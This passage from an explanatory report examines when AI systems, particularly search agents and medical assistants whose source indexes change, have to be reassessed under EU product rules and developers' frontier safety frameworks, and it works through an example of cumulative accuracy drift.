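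A plan for live web search would be much harder to write because the manufacturer can't describe next month's web pages or test them before the device reads them. Some reference tools for doctors fall outside these rules because American law exempts certain software from device regulation if a professional can independently check the basis for its recommendations.

### When AI developers test again

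The leading AI developers also have safety frameworks that say when they will test their most capable models for severe risks. Early versions tied new tests to changes in the model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies. None of these early triggers depended on the documents a model could read.

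Later rules focus more on the system around the model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, including major new features, if the earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for an updated safety report when a model's capabilities or uses change materially, for example when it gains access to additional tools. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar trigger at OpenAI for new integrations that increase risk.

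OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet that code, also takes tools into account when it defines risk levels. Its highest level for cyberattacks covers models that, when given tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tests covered models before deployment and may assess them again afterwards. It also records why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning might fail.

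Such a list could include a source change, such as giving a model access to a database of unpublished software flaws. A developer has to decide to add a tool, and can test the model before doing so. But the results an existing tool returns may change on somebody else's server, and none of these triggers expressly covers an ordinary update to a search index.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company likewise requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Changes to the web don't move a publicly released model to a new stage, so these reviews can't catch the effects of those changes. OpenAI relies on monitoring to find problems that appear after release.

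The company has also begun to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. These first guidelines concern training, but a safety case for a released search agent would also have to state which sources the evidence covers.

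### Reassessing every update or trusting the version number

A full assessment after every source change would be unworkable. If an assessment took a week, an index updated nightly would have changed seven times before the assessment was finished. Waiting would also delay corrections, such as a revised dose. CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems.

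EU product rules reduce this burden somewhat, because after a substantial modification a provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. This helps most when the effects are easy to isolate, as with a new login page, and less with a new index, which can change answers on subjects nobody expected it to affect.

Rules that require a new assessment only when the model version changes can miss the effects of a changed corpus. When Ning and Li enlarged an index sevenfold, about one answer in ten changed beyond ordinary variation, but such rules would not have required a new test. The EU definition avoids this problem in principle because it depends on compliance and purpose. In practice, a provider that checks for changes only when it releases a new version may never find out that a corpus change has affected compliance.

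Approving a range of changes in advance is a workable compromise for sources that the provider controls, but the limits have to prevent small losses from adding up. Suppose a medical assistant answers 475 of 500 test questions correctly when the provider first assesses it. The plan lets each nightly update lose one question compared with the night before. After 30 updates, the assistant could be down to 445, a fall from 95% to 89%, without breaking the plan. If the plan instead allowed a total loss of five questions from the original score, the sixth such update would fail. (A real limit would also have to allow for chance variation in the answers.)

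CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the AI Act, in which providers would periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It notes that this would raise compliance costs. Ning and Li's compatibility audit, run against the original snapshot, could serve as this check, but no regulator has adopted it as a legal test.
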